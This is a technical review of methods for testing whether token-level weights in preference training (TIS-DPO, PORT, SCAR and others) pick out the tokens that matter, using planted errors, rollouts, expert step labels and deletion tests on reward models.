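If a response loses because it omits something, none of its words is the error, so a reference made of marked words in that response can't record the reason. Three-quarters of the answers in Wu and colleagues' data left out information that the source passages contained. Annotators could mark the words in the other response that supply the missing information, but they would need to see both responses. Research on translation offers some support for showing both, since annotators who mark two translations side by side choose error spans more consistently than those who mark each one alone.

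A reference for checking weights could be fairly small. If five people annotated both responses in each of 200 preference pairs, they would produce 2,000 annotations. At the pace and pay that Wu and colleagues report, this would take 200 hours and cost $3,300. The experimenter would have to keep these pairs out of the estimator's training data. The annotations that Liu and colleagues propose collecting to improve TIS-DPO therefore couldn't also be used to test it.

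## Can a correct answer be planted or computed?

A reference made by annotators depends on their judgment of which words mattered. An experimenter can avoid this by putting a known error into a good response, or by inventing a task and setting the reward of every token in it. In subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, the experimenter can also use sampling to estimate how much each token changed the chance of success.

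### Planting an error

To plant an error, the experimenter takes a good response, changes one word to make it wrong, and labels the original as chosen and the altered version as rejected. The responses differ in only one place, so the reason for the preference must lie there. The experimenter then runs the estimator on the pair and checks how highly it ranks the altered word.

Suppose someone asks how to keep spare batteries. The original answer is "Store spare batteries in a cool place away from metal", and the altered one replaces "cool" with "hot". An estimator gives "metal" a weight of 2.4, "hot" a weight of 2.1, and every other word less than 2. The altered word outweighs eight of the other nine, so its rank percentile is 88.9%, but it counts as a miss because it isn't the heaviest.

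The hit rate, the share of pairs in which the altered word has the largest weight, is the stricter of these measures. Random weights would score 10% on ten-word responses and 1% on hundred-word ones, so the hit rate needs a separate baseline for each length. The rank percentile has the same baseline at any length and gives credit for near misses. Reporting both makes sense.

An estimator could also score well just by giving improbable tokens high weights, because "hot" is an improbable word in advice about batteries. To rule this out, the experimenter can make another copy with a harmless change, such as "chilly" for "cool", and label that copy as rejected too. If "chilly" gets a weight of 2.0 where "hot" got 2.1, the estimator is mostly responding to improbability. The model should assign the harmless word about the same probability as the wrong one. An estimator that responded only to improbability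 would then give the wrong word the higher weight about half the time.

The error should also be recognisable from the prompt and the text before it. Suppose a response says that a shop reopens on "Tuesday 5 May" and the experimenter changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday". When a model processes the text from left to right, there may be no evidence of an error until "5". An estimator that put its weight on "5" would then be penalised for a reasonable answer.

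For TIS-DPO, the experimenter has to keep the planted pairs out of the data that trains the contrastive models. Otherwise the negative model could learn that "hot" follows "in a" just from being trained on that sentence.

Some estimators would fail this test because of how they assign weights. OTPO, for example, gives high weights to tokens with a close counterpart in the other response. Every word except "hot" has an almost perfect counterpart, so OTPO would probably rank "hot", the error, near the bottom. That would be good evidence that OTPO's weights don't locate errors.

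Planted errors are cleaner than natural ones. A real rejected response may have a poor tone, an omission and two mistakes, and its later sentences often build on the first mistake. Letting a model rewrite everything after the planted word would make the response more natural, but might add unrecorded errors. An estimator that can't find a single planted error is unlikely to find natural ones, but one that finds 90% of planted errors might still do badly on real data.

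### What PORT measures

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a token-weighting method meant to protect training from wrong preference labels, and says the method allows "more accurate identification of corrupted regions". A planted-error test would be a natural way to check this.

PORT ranks all the tokens in a training batch by the probability the model gives them. At each position, it subtracts the chosen token's percentile from the rejected token's to get a gap $\Delta$ between −1 and 1. Both tokens then get the weight $1.5\,e^{-0.3\Delta}$, which lies between 1.11 and 2.02. The weight is low where the rejected token is much more probable than the chosen one, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of a bad label.

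The PORT experiments flip the labels of whole pairs, usually 20 to 40% of them. A flipped label is wrong for the entire response, so there is no record of which tokens PORT should have found. The main results measure the trained models' responses. With 30% of labels flipped on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, the PORT version of LLaMA2-7B beat the starting model in 67.6% of GPT-4's consistent verdicts, compared with 56.8% for plain DPO. On a safety test of 100 prompts, a classifier judged 55% of PORT's responses safe and 42% of DPO's.

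These results are encouraging for training, but they don't show that the weights identify the important tokens. In one published example, someone asks how to push their sister into a river, and the classifier counts the PORT model's rambling reply about Mother's Day as harmless.

The closest thing to a direct check compares the percentile gap with the quantity that should determine the weights under PORT's theory. Across 8,752 tokens, their correlation is 0.45, so the gap accounts for only about 20% of the quantity's variance. The quantity is the probability that the pair's label is wrong multiplied by the size of the token's gradient. It measures how much harm the token could do in training, and even a correct token can have a large value.

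Zhu and colleagues also split 128 pairs into halves according to how far the untrained model ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. During PORT training, the loss fell faster for the well-separated half. A separate reward model agreed with the labels for 82.8% of pairs in that half and 59.4% in the other, so the split is related to label quality. But this result also concerns whole pairs, and the score used to split them relies on the same kind of percentile as the weights.

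A planted test of PORT should label the altered response as chosen, because the method is supposed to reduce the influence of errors in preferred text. Suppose "hot" is at the 10th percentile of the batch and "cool" is at the 60th. The gap is 0.5, which gives the edited word a weight of 1.29. Every word before the edit gets 1.5 because the two responses are identical there, so PORT would pass. The test should also include errors that add a word. After an added word, every position pairs two unrelated tokens, and PORT's weights could vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the error.

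### Setting the reward of every token

Planting an error shows where it is, but not how much each of the other tokens is worth. An artificial task can supply both, because the experimenter sets the token rewards before generating any preferences. Part of this is already common practice. In one of PORT's noise settings, for example, the chance of a wrong label depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards under a Bradley-Terry model. The artificial task also builds each response's reward from token rewards.

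Suppose responses are strings of symbols, and the reference model draws each symbol independently. The symbol A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of −1, and all others have a reward of 0. The experimenter generates pairs of strings, adds up the rewards in each string, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to label the pairs, so some labels are wrong at a known rate.

The correct answer under DPO's convention follows from a short calculation. Because the symbols are independent, the value of a prefix depends only on how many positions remain. Each token's share is then its reward minus a constant,

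$$c = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the symbols the reference model might draw. If A and B each have a 10% chance and $\beta$ is 1, then $c$ is 0.10. The table also shows the weights that the D version of TIS-DPO would assign if both of its contrastive models were trained perfectly.

| Symbol | Reward set by the experimenter | Share under DPO's convention | Ideal TIS-DPO weight if chosen | Ideal TIS-DPO weight if rejected |
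|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 4.48 | 0.22 |
| B | −1 | −1.10 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| Any other | 0 | −0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The ideal weights let the experimenter tell whether an error comes from the formula or from training. With ideal contrastive models, the formula gives A a weight of 4.48 in chosen strings. If the real models give it a weight of 2, they need more data or more training.

The calculation also reveals a weakness in the formula. In this task, the ideal log ratio between the contrastive models is $2r/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, every reward above 0.075 would hit the clamp's upper limit, so tokens worth 0.1 and 10 would get the same weight. Real models may not reach this ideal, but nobody could detect the problem in a dataset without known rewards.

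The experimenter can make the task harder by letting one symbol change the value of the next, as "not" does in English. The conventions then give different answers, as they did for "Sorry, no", so the experimenter has to choose the target of importance before scoring anything.

AttentionPO and the P version of TIS-DPO rely on prompts written in words, so they need real text rather than strings of symbols. The experimenter could take ordinary responses and simulate an annotator with a known rule, for example one who adds a point for every metric unit and subtracts one for every imperial unit. The experimenter would then know which words determine the reward. An estimator that passes this test could still fail on real preferences, because people's reasons are seldom as simple as a count of words.

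### Estimating token values by sampling

When a program can check answers, the experimenter doesn't have to invent the rewards. The experimenter stops a solution after token $t$ and has a model complete it many times. The share of these completions, called rollouts, that reach the right answer estimates $p_t$, the chance of success from that prefix. The token's credit is $p_t - p_{t-1}$. If 70% of rollouts starting just before a token succeed, and 20% of those starting just after it do, the token's credit is −0.5.

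This can take an enormous amount of computation. With $K$ rollouts per prefix, the standard error of a token's credit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{K} + \frac{p_{t-1}(1-p_{t-1})}{K}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{K}}.$$

The worst case is when both chances are one half, because $p(1-p)$ is then 0.25. For a change of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, we need $\sqrt{0.5/K} = 0.05$, which gives $K = 200$. A response of 300 tokens therefore takes about 60,000 rollouts. If the average rollout adds 150 tokens, the model must generate 9 million tokens to score one response.

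Even that is not enough to pick out the important tokens reliably. If none of the 300 tokens had any effect, about 14 would still show a change of more than two standard errors by chance. Errors in neighbouring tokens' credits are also linked, because the estimate for each prefix is added to one token's credit and subtracted from the next token's. An overestimate can therefore make one token look helpful and the next one harmful.

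Estimating the success rate takes far fewer rollouts when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. At a success rate of about 5%, 38 rollouts per prefix give the same precision as 200 in the worst case.

### Two early uses of rollouts

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used rollouts to improve reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a separate value network to predict the chance of success from each prefix. VinePPO replaces the network's predictions with the average result of nine rollouts. To save computation, it estimates one credit for each reasoning step and assigns that credit to every token in the step.

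The VinePPO paper checked the estimates from VinePPO and a value network against a reference, the average of 256 rollouts per prefix, whose standard error is at most 0.031. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The value network was never correct in more than about 65% of cases, while VinePPO was correct in 70 to 90%, which is surprisingly good for nine rollouts. If the reference is exactly 0.5, nine rollouts can't produce a correct estimate, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high score must come largely from prefixes where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

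Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and found that, for most of training, the value network picked the best one about as often as a random guess would. Yet the network explained 70 to 90% of the variance in outcomes, which is usually a sign of good training. A network can probably explain a lot of variance by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one. Token weights could have the same fault, which is a reason to test them within responses.

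In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 100 wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 100 to harder problems from MATH, and ran 64 rollouts after every token. They defined the critical token as the first one from which no rollout succeeded and after which the success rate stayed below 5%.

They found such a token in all 100 MATH solutions and in 99 of the GSM8K ones. This is expected, because a solution that has already stated a wrong answer can hardly recover, so the success rate must reach zero somewhere. They learned more by banning the critical token and making the model write a different one in its place. Success rose from zero to about 30% for a single attempt, and with 64 attempts the model solved over 90% of the problems at least once.

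The critical token differed from the one that people had marked as the error in 65% of GSM8K solutions and 87% of MATH solutions. On MATH, it came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. In one example, the model writes "owed" where "paid" was possible, and never recovers from that choice. When the critical token comes after the marked error, the model presumably still has some chance of correcting its mistake.

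A person would mark the first false statement, whereas rollouts identify the point where a particular model no longer has a chance of reaching the correct answer. A rollout reference can therefore penalise an estimator for finding the error a person would mark.

Lin and colleagues report that their rollouts used about 581,000 extra tokens per GSM8K solution and 7.6 million per MATH solution. If each rollout was about as long as the text it replaced, the solutions were roughly 135 and 490 tokens long. The number of extra tokens rises with the square of the solution's length, because a longer solution has more prefixes and each needs longer completions.

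To avoid the compute that rollouts need, they trained one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then compared the probabilities the two gave each token, much as the S version of TIS-DPO does. They estimated that this took 0.002% as much compute as rollouts on GSM8K. That figure counts a pass over a whole solution as equal to generating one token. Counting tokens on both sides would bring it closer to 0.3%, which is still very little. DPO weighted by these scores averaged 77.2% accuracy on GSM8K across three models, compared with 70.5% for plain DPO from the same starting point.

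These training results don't show whether the low-compute scores identify the critical tokens. The 200 solutions with rollout labels would be a good way to test that. The experimenter could count how often the low-compute score identifies the exact critical token and how often it comes within five tokens of it.

### Scoring weights against rollouts

Later work has found substitutes for full sampling that take less compute. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from solutions the model gets right. It replaces a token with each of the next most likely candidates and lets the model finish by always taking its most likely token. If every replacement leads to a wrong answer, it labels the original token critical. With three candidates, a 300-token solution needs 900 completions rather than 60,000. However, the result for each token is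 only a yes or no, and the single completion from a prefix can fail even when most randomly sampled completions from that prefix would succeed.

Singh and colleagues came closest to testing a token reward directly. In their comparison, sampled values pointed towards better accuracy, but log-ratio rewards did not.

An experimenter can test an estimator against rollouts without finding the credit of every token, by drawing one heavy and one light token from each of many responses and comparing the average credit of the two groups. Each response then needs four prefixes, one before and one after each token. With 500 responses and eight rollouts per prefix, the test takes 16,000 rollouts, about a quarter of the number needed to score one 300-token response in full. Sampling noise then gives the average difference a standard error of at most 0.016. Real variation between responses adds to the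 error, but the test would easily detect an average difference of 0.1.

The experimenter should look for large drops in success rate within wrong solutions and large gains within correct ones. The light tokens should come from similar positions, because the success rate may change more in some parts of a solution than in others.

Rollouts can also supply the answer under DPO's convention, which isn't the same as the change in success. If a correct solution has a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, the value of a prefix is

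$$V = \beta \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big),$$

where $p$ is the success rate of rollouts from the reference model. A token's share is the change in $V$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a token that raises the success rate from 20% to 50% gets a share of 0.09, and one that raises it from 1% to 4% gets 0.14. An estimator meant to recover DPO's shares should rank the second token higher, although the first improves the chance of success ten times as much. Small success rates matter a great deal here and take many rollouts to measure, since 200 rollouts at 1% produce only about two successes.

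The choice of sampling model affects the answer under either definition. Suppose a token sets up the right equation. It might raise a weak model's chance of success from 10% to 60%, while a strong model solves the problem 95% of the time with or without it. The token's credit is then 0.5 for the weak model and 0 for the strong one, and both values are correct. If the weights are used in training, the obvious model to sample from is the one being trained, but its credits go out of date as it improves.

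### Labels for whole steps

Experts can mark errors in mathematical solutions more authoritatively than most readers can judge a chatbot's tone, provided the marks don't have to be too fine-grained. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step or confirmed that there was none. They marked only the earliest error because later steps can be valid deductions from a wrong number, which makes it hard to say whether those steps are correct.

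Three experts marked each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They dropped the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 96% of the correct grade-school ones but only 48% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, the hardest source of problems. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but the set probably leaves out many of the most difficult cases.

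ProcessBench also shows a serious flaw in using rollouts as a standard. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking only the final answer would count all of these as successes. On hard problems, rollouts can therefore credit a token for leading to a correct answer that was reached despite faulty reasoning.

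Zheng and colleagues think this is one reason models trained on rollout labels did badly on their test. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. Math-Shepherd, trained on rollout labels, averaged 31.5, and two Llama-based models trained in roughly the same way scored 28.4 and 26.6. Their own model, trained on human step labels, scored 56.5, but it was built on a model specialised in mathematics, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low score for a model trained on automatically generated step labels, and concludes that annotations of individual steps remain particularly important for this test.

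To test token weights with ProcessBench, the experimenter could pair each of its 2,221 flawed solutions with a correct solution to the same problem, average the flawed solution's weights within each step, and check whether the step with the highest average is the one the experts marked. Adding up the weights instead would favour long steps. The flawed solutions have between five and nine steps on average, so a random choice would be right roughly 11 to 19% of the time. Errors cluster in the early steps, so always choosing the most common error position would do better and is a fairer baseline.

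This test could show that an estimator finds the sentence containing the error, but it couldn't distinguish an estimator that puts its weight on the false number in that sentence from one that puts it on the full stop.

### Preferences without a checker

Most preference data concern questions whose answers no program can grade. A chatbot's refusal to help with a burglary might be too blunt or too vague, but there is no correct final answer to compare it with. A reward model could score the rollouts instead, but the resulting values would reflect that model's preferences and errors.

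People could judge the rollouts. Scoring every token of one 300-token response with 60,000 rollouts would take 1,000 hours at a minute per judgment. Comparing heavy and light tokens with 16,000 rollouts would take about 270 hours if judges only marked each completed response as acceptable or not. That is in the same range as the 200 hours estimated for the annotated reference set, and the judges wouldn't have to say which words mattered.

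## Does changing a heavily weighted token change the preference?

A deletion test is possible because a reward model can score an edited response in a single pass, which takes far less computation than rollouts. The experimenter removes the most heavily weighted tokens from a response, scores what is left, and compares the drop in score with the drop from removing the same number of random tokens.

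The expected result depends on the estimator. Replacing the tokens that TIS-DPO weights most heavily should lower the score of a chosen response but raise the score of a rejected one, because the heaviest tokens in a rejected response are those to which the negative model assigns a higher probability than the positive model does. OTPO's weights don't indicate whether the score should rise or fall, so the experimenter can compare only the size of the change. The rest of the text stays fixed, so the test measures only the effect of replacing tokens, not the other quantities that "importance" can refer to.

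### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two scores for this kind of test. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top tokens go, and sufficiency is the drop when only they stay. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of a response and $T$ for its top tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = r(y) - r(y \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = r(y) - r(T).$$

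Good weights give a high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency. (ERASER uses the probability of the predicted class where these formulas have a reward.)

Suppose an estimator gives "won't" and "illegal" the highest weights in "Sorry, I won't. That's illegal." The scores below are invented.

| Text given to the reward model | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry, I won't. That's illegal. | 2.0 | |
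| Sorry, I. That's. | 0.4 | 1.6 (comprehensiveness) |
| won't illegal | 1.5 | 0.5 (sufficiency) |
| Two random words removed, average | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Only two random words kept, average | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The weights beat random choice on both measures. If the rival response scores 1.0, removing the two heavily weighted words lowers the refusal's chance of winning from 73% to 35%, which also reverses the preference. But five words form only ten pairs, and a random ranking would pick the same pair one time in ten, so the experimenter needs to test many responses.

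DeYoung and colleagues repeat the removal for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They compare each method with ten random rankings. Computing comprehensiveness this way requires 56 scores per response.

Their results show that token weights can match human judgments better than another method's and still have lower comprehensiveness. They compared attention weights with LIME, a method that changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. On movie reviews, attention matched the words people had marked better than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28 on a measure similar to average precision). Yet its comprehensiveness was only 0.13, compared with 0.19 for LIME and 0.06 for random scores. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets. The result may not carry over to AttentionPO, because LIME has an advantage in a test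 that alters inputs, as it is built from altered inputs, and because the attention weights came from small classifiers.

The deletion test also uses only the order of the weights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that this puts methods with many similar scores at a disadvantage, since a little noise can change how words rank. GAW-PO might have the same problem because its weights all lie in a narrow range.

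### When the score falls because the text is broken

A reward model may give "Sorry, I. That's." a low score just because it is ungrammatical. The random control only partly corrects for this, because removing a verb usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, while removing "very" does not.

An experiment with images shows how large this problem can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the first classifier had not been trained on damaged pictures, rather than because information was lost.

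*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations replace each token with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it. This keeps the length the same, but a response full of placeholders is unlike anything in a reward model's training data.

A fluent replacement is better. A language model could turn "That's illegal" into "That's my decision", which removes the legal objection and leaves a normal sentence. For comparison, it should also rewrite a random phrase of the same length. But rewriting can itself change the score, for instance by polishing the style. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a correction from earlier work by Reber and colleagues that uses two rewrites. The first removes the feature and the second restores it. The experimenter then compares the two rewritten versions, since both carry traces of rewriting.

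Some edits will still fail. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reducing a reward model's reliance on superficial cues, discards an edited response if it is empty, is identical to the original or shares too few tokens with it. Where the subject requires it, *DynaCF* also checks that the numbers are unchanged. If no valid edit remains, it records a sensitivity of zero, which is a cautious choice in training. In a test of token weights, a zero would count as evidence that the phrase had no effect, so the experimenter should exclude the response.

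### Removing tokens and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned their observation into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, they remove the pixels that a method ranks highest, then train a new classifier from scratch and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each setting. Removing pixels according to a good ranking should lower accuracy faster than removing them at random. On three large image datasets, several popular methods did no better than random.

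They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last, and removed features in ranked order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

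For preference data, the experimenter could remove the 30% of tokens with the highest weights from every response, train a new reward model on the altered pairs, and measure how often it predicts the labels of held-out pairs altered the same way. With TIS-DPO, the removal itself could reveal the label, because the weights depend on it. The word "illegal" tends to get a high weight in chosen responses and a low weight in rejected ones, so the experimenter would remove it from the chosen responses and leave it in the rejected ones. The new reward model could then learn that responses containing "illegal" are rejected. Ranking the tokens of both responses by the size of their log ratio, without using the label, would avoid this.

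A ranking can also improve its ROAR score without containing more information. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred importance maps for images. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet one kind lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It seems to do this by changing the shape of what the test removes. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half of each picture as scattered random pixels left accuracy at 71%, while removing half as one random block left it at 28%.

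Text probably has a similar bias, because readers and models can often guess a missing word from its neighbours but can't guess a missing clause. If an estimator's heavy tokens come in runs, the random control should remove runs of the same lengths.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new reward model's accuracy reflects the information left in the damaged data, which may differ from what the original reward model used. If the same information appears twice in a response, accuracy may not fall until both copies are removed.

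### Phrases that stand in for each other

Repeated information also distorts deletion tests done without retraining. Suppose a refusal contains "I won't help" and "That's illegal", and the reward model gives a score of 1 to any response with at least one of them. Deleting either phrase alone leaves the score at 1, so a deletion test makes both look unimportant. A sufficiency test reveals the problem, because each phrase earns the full score by itself.

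The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, handles this case. It adds the phrases one at a time in every possible order and gives each phrase its average contribution on arrival. Here whichever phrase comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 0.5. In general, if a response has $N$ units and $v(S)$ is the score when only the units in $S$ are present, the value of unit $i$ is

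$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to the score of the full response minus the score of an empty one. A unit that never changes the score gets a value of zero, and two units with identical effects get the same value.

Two phrases can have the same Shapley values whether either one is enough to earn the reward or both are needed. If the reward model gave a score of 1 only when both phrases were present, each would again get 0.5, but deleting either would now reduce the score to 0. The deletion test is therefore still needed to find the effect of a single edit.

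*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score across a response during reinforcement learning. Calculating them exactly requires scoring every subset of units, which means over a million subsets for a 20-word response if each word is a unit. For longer responses, SCAR therefore treats whole phrases or sentences as units. It also approximates Shapley values with Owen values, which place units in groups and, when valuing one unit, add or remove each of the other groups as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of units.

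SCAR was tested on three tasks with five random seeds each. The figures are average reward-model scores on held-out prompts, and their scale differs between tasks.

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Reward spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

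The same reward models supplied both the credit and the final scores. Separate language models acting as judges preferred SCAR's output to that of ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions. They preferred it to the output of a method that divides the reward by attention in 60.3% of comparisons for summaries and 54.9% for instructions.

The credit a token gets can differ from what a reader would assign. One review calls some scenes "initially disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". The word "moving" gets 4.0, while "sit" gets −1.8 and "disturbing" gets only −0.5, although a reader would probably attribute most of the negative impression to "disturbing".

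These values share the weakness of the deletion test. SCAR replaces missing units with empty spaces, and many of the subsets it scores have large gaps. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a reward model can score partial text sensibly. They say that ideally the language model would fill the gaps and the reward would be averaged over its completions.

SCAR also sets the value of an empty response to 0, which is a problem. Adding 10 to all of a reward model's scores would leave every preference unchanged but add $10/N$ to the value of each of the $N$ units, which could turn a negative value positive. Subtracting the score of a blank response first would remove this effect.

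### Explaining reward models by editing responses

Other researchers edit responses to explain a reward model rather than to check token weights. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o rewrite both responses in a pair along 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and correctness. For each attribute, GPT-4o found the relevant words and then based its edits on them, making the preferred response worse or the other better. An edit counts as a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference.

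In tests of three reward models on three datasets, at least one edit to each response reversed the preference for 69% of pairs from a harmlessness dataset, 80% from a helpfulness dataset and 33% from a third dataset with much longer responses. For random rewrites by GPT-4o, the figures were 22%, 21% and 4%.

These edits change a quality of the response, often by changing several words at once, so when the preference reverses, an experimenter can't tell which word caused it. The experimenter could adapt the method by having the language model edit the phrase the estimator weights most heavily, rather than letting the model choose which words to change. Edits to a random phrase would serve as the control.

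Later work uses such edits to improve reward models. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes the prompts from Jiang and colleagues in its search for failures. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates training examples by improving one attribute while preserving the others.

*RewardExplainer* replaces the fixed list of attributes with descriptions from a language model, which it trains to describe what made one response score higher than another. It tests each description with two edits. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that score. Descriptions that pass both tests become preferred examples for further training.

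For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's descriptions passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for Jiang and colleagues' method. On the other two reward models, the best explainers reached 41% and 45%. More than half of these descriptions failed at least one test, even though the explainers were trained on this kind of feedback.

Testing token weights by both deleting and adding text would also help. In the refusal with two interchangeable phrases, deleting "That's illegal" doesn't change the score, but adding it to a response with neither phrase raises the score from 0 to 1.

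### What a pass or a failure means

If an estimator passes a well-controlled deletion test, its weights describe what this reward model responds to, which may include its mistakes. In an example about betting on dog fights, Jiang and colleagues found that one reward model scored a refusal higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added incorrect information. An estimator that put high weights on the insults would pass a deletion test with that model.

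Reward models can agree on a preference for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues found that two models preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number. One reversed its preference after several kinds of edits, including ones that made the response less appropriate, relevant or assertive. Among the kinds of edits that most affected the other model, only changes to sensitivity and informativeness reversed its preference. The same token weights could therefore pass this test with one model and fail it with the other.

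Using several reward models trained on different data would therefore be sensible. The experimenter should also leave out pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the human label. This could exclude a large share of the pairs, since the reward model that Cao and colleagues trained for summaries matched only about 74% of held-out preferences. Human readers could also compare some of the edited responses with the rival response, to check whether the edits change people's preferences too.

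An estimator can also pass because it was built from the model that does the scoring. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in a reward model's score when a padding token takes its place. Their method, P2T, avoids scoring every replacement by using the gradient of the reward, $\nabla_{e_i} R$, with respect to the token's embedding $e_i$:

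$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top} (e_i - e_{\text{pad}}).$$

One forward and one backward pass estimate the influence of every token. Replacing tokens and rescoring with the same reward model would mainly test how closely these estimates approximate that model's behavior.

P2T is also evidence that accurate influence values don't always improve training. It uses a reward model that scores each reasoning step. Within a step, it ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score and gives the most influential tokens the largest share of the step's reward or penalty. A token that lowered the score of a good step can therefore receive extra credit. Wu, Tan and colleagues also tried a version that kept the sign of each token's influence, and it trained worse, possibly because the positive and negative terms within a step didn't balance.

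In the main comparison, P2T raised one model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8%. But the baseline, ordinary GRPO, used no step scores, so the gain could come from the step scores, the token weights or both. The weights make a fairly small difference to the reward at the default setting, where a token with 20% of a step's influence gets a reward only 10% larger than the step's score.

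An estimator designed for training could fail the deletion test without being a bad estimator. In the earlier refusal example, "That's" had the largest gradient and "Sorry" had the largest share of the reward under DPO's convention, but removing either word would leave the refusal in place. A failed test would be stronger evidence against TI-DPO, because Yang and colleagues define a critical token by its effect on the reward.

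## Do the weights follow content, or position and vocabulary?

Some useful checks need only the weights and the procedure that produced them, whereas deletion tests need a reward model and a reference set needs annotators or rollouts. These checks test whether a token's weight depends on what the token does in the response, or only on its position and which word it is.

### Weights that rise along a response

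Liu and colleagues averaged the TIS-DPO weights at each position across their dataset and found that the average rises with position in long responses, both chosen and rejected. They call this a systematic bias. They suspect that the contrastive models, which learn from whole responses, give stronger signals once they have more context.

TIS-DPO uses the log ratio with opposite signs in chosen and rejected responses. If the positive model gave all later text a higher probability than the negative model did, weights would rise in chosen responses and fall in rejected ones. The simplest explanation for a rise in both is that the two models increasingly diverge as a response goes on, with the positive model favouring the chosen text and the negative model favouring the rejected text.

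Memorisation could cause this rise, because the contrastive models have already trained on the responses they score, and a longer opening may make a familiar response easier to recognise. If the rise disappeared on held-out pairs, memorisation would be the likely reason. The averaging could also contribute. Only long responses have a 400th token, so the averages at the 10th and 400th tokens cover different sets of responses. Drawing the whole curve from responses of at least 400 tokens would remove this difference.

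To counteract the trend, Liu and colleagues multiply the weight of token number $N$ by $0.995^{N-1}$.

| Measure | D version | D version with decay |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Win rate against DPO | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| Harm score (lower is safer) | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Helpfulness score | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| MT-Bench | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Every measure improves, but only slightly. If the safety test had 600 prompts, the gain would amount to about seven responses.

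The decay leaves the 300th token with only $0.995^{299}$ of its weight, or about 22%. To cancel this, the average weight at token 300 before the decay would have to be 4.5 times the average at token 1. No weight in a chosen response can exceed 4.48, so if the average starts near 1, almost every token around position 300 would have to be at the upper limit. The decay therefore almost certainly reverses the trend and makes early tokens the heaviest. The better results could come from favouring early tokens, so they don't confirm that the original trend was an error.

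Over 300 tokens, the decay also cuts the average weight roughly in half. The smaller weights probably don't explain the improvement, since the safety rate fell to 95.8% when Liu and colleagues halved every weight by setting $k$ to 0.5. A cleaner correction would divide each weight by the average weight at its position, which removes the trend without adding an opposite one.

### Methods with opposite ideas about position

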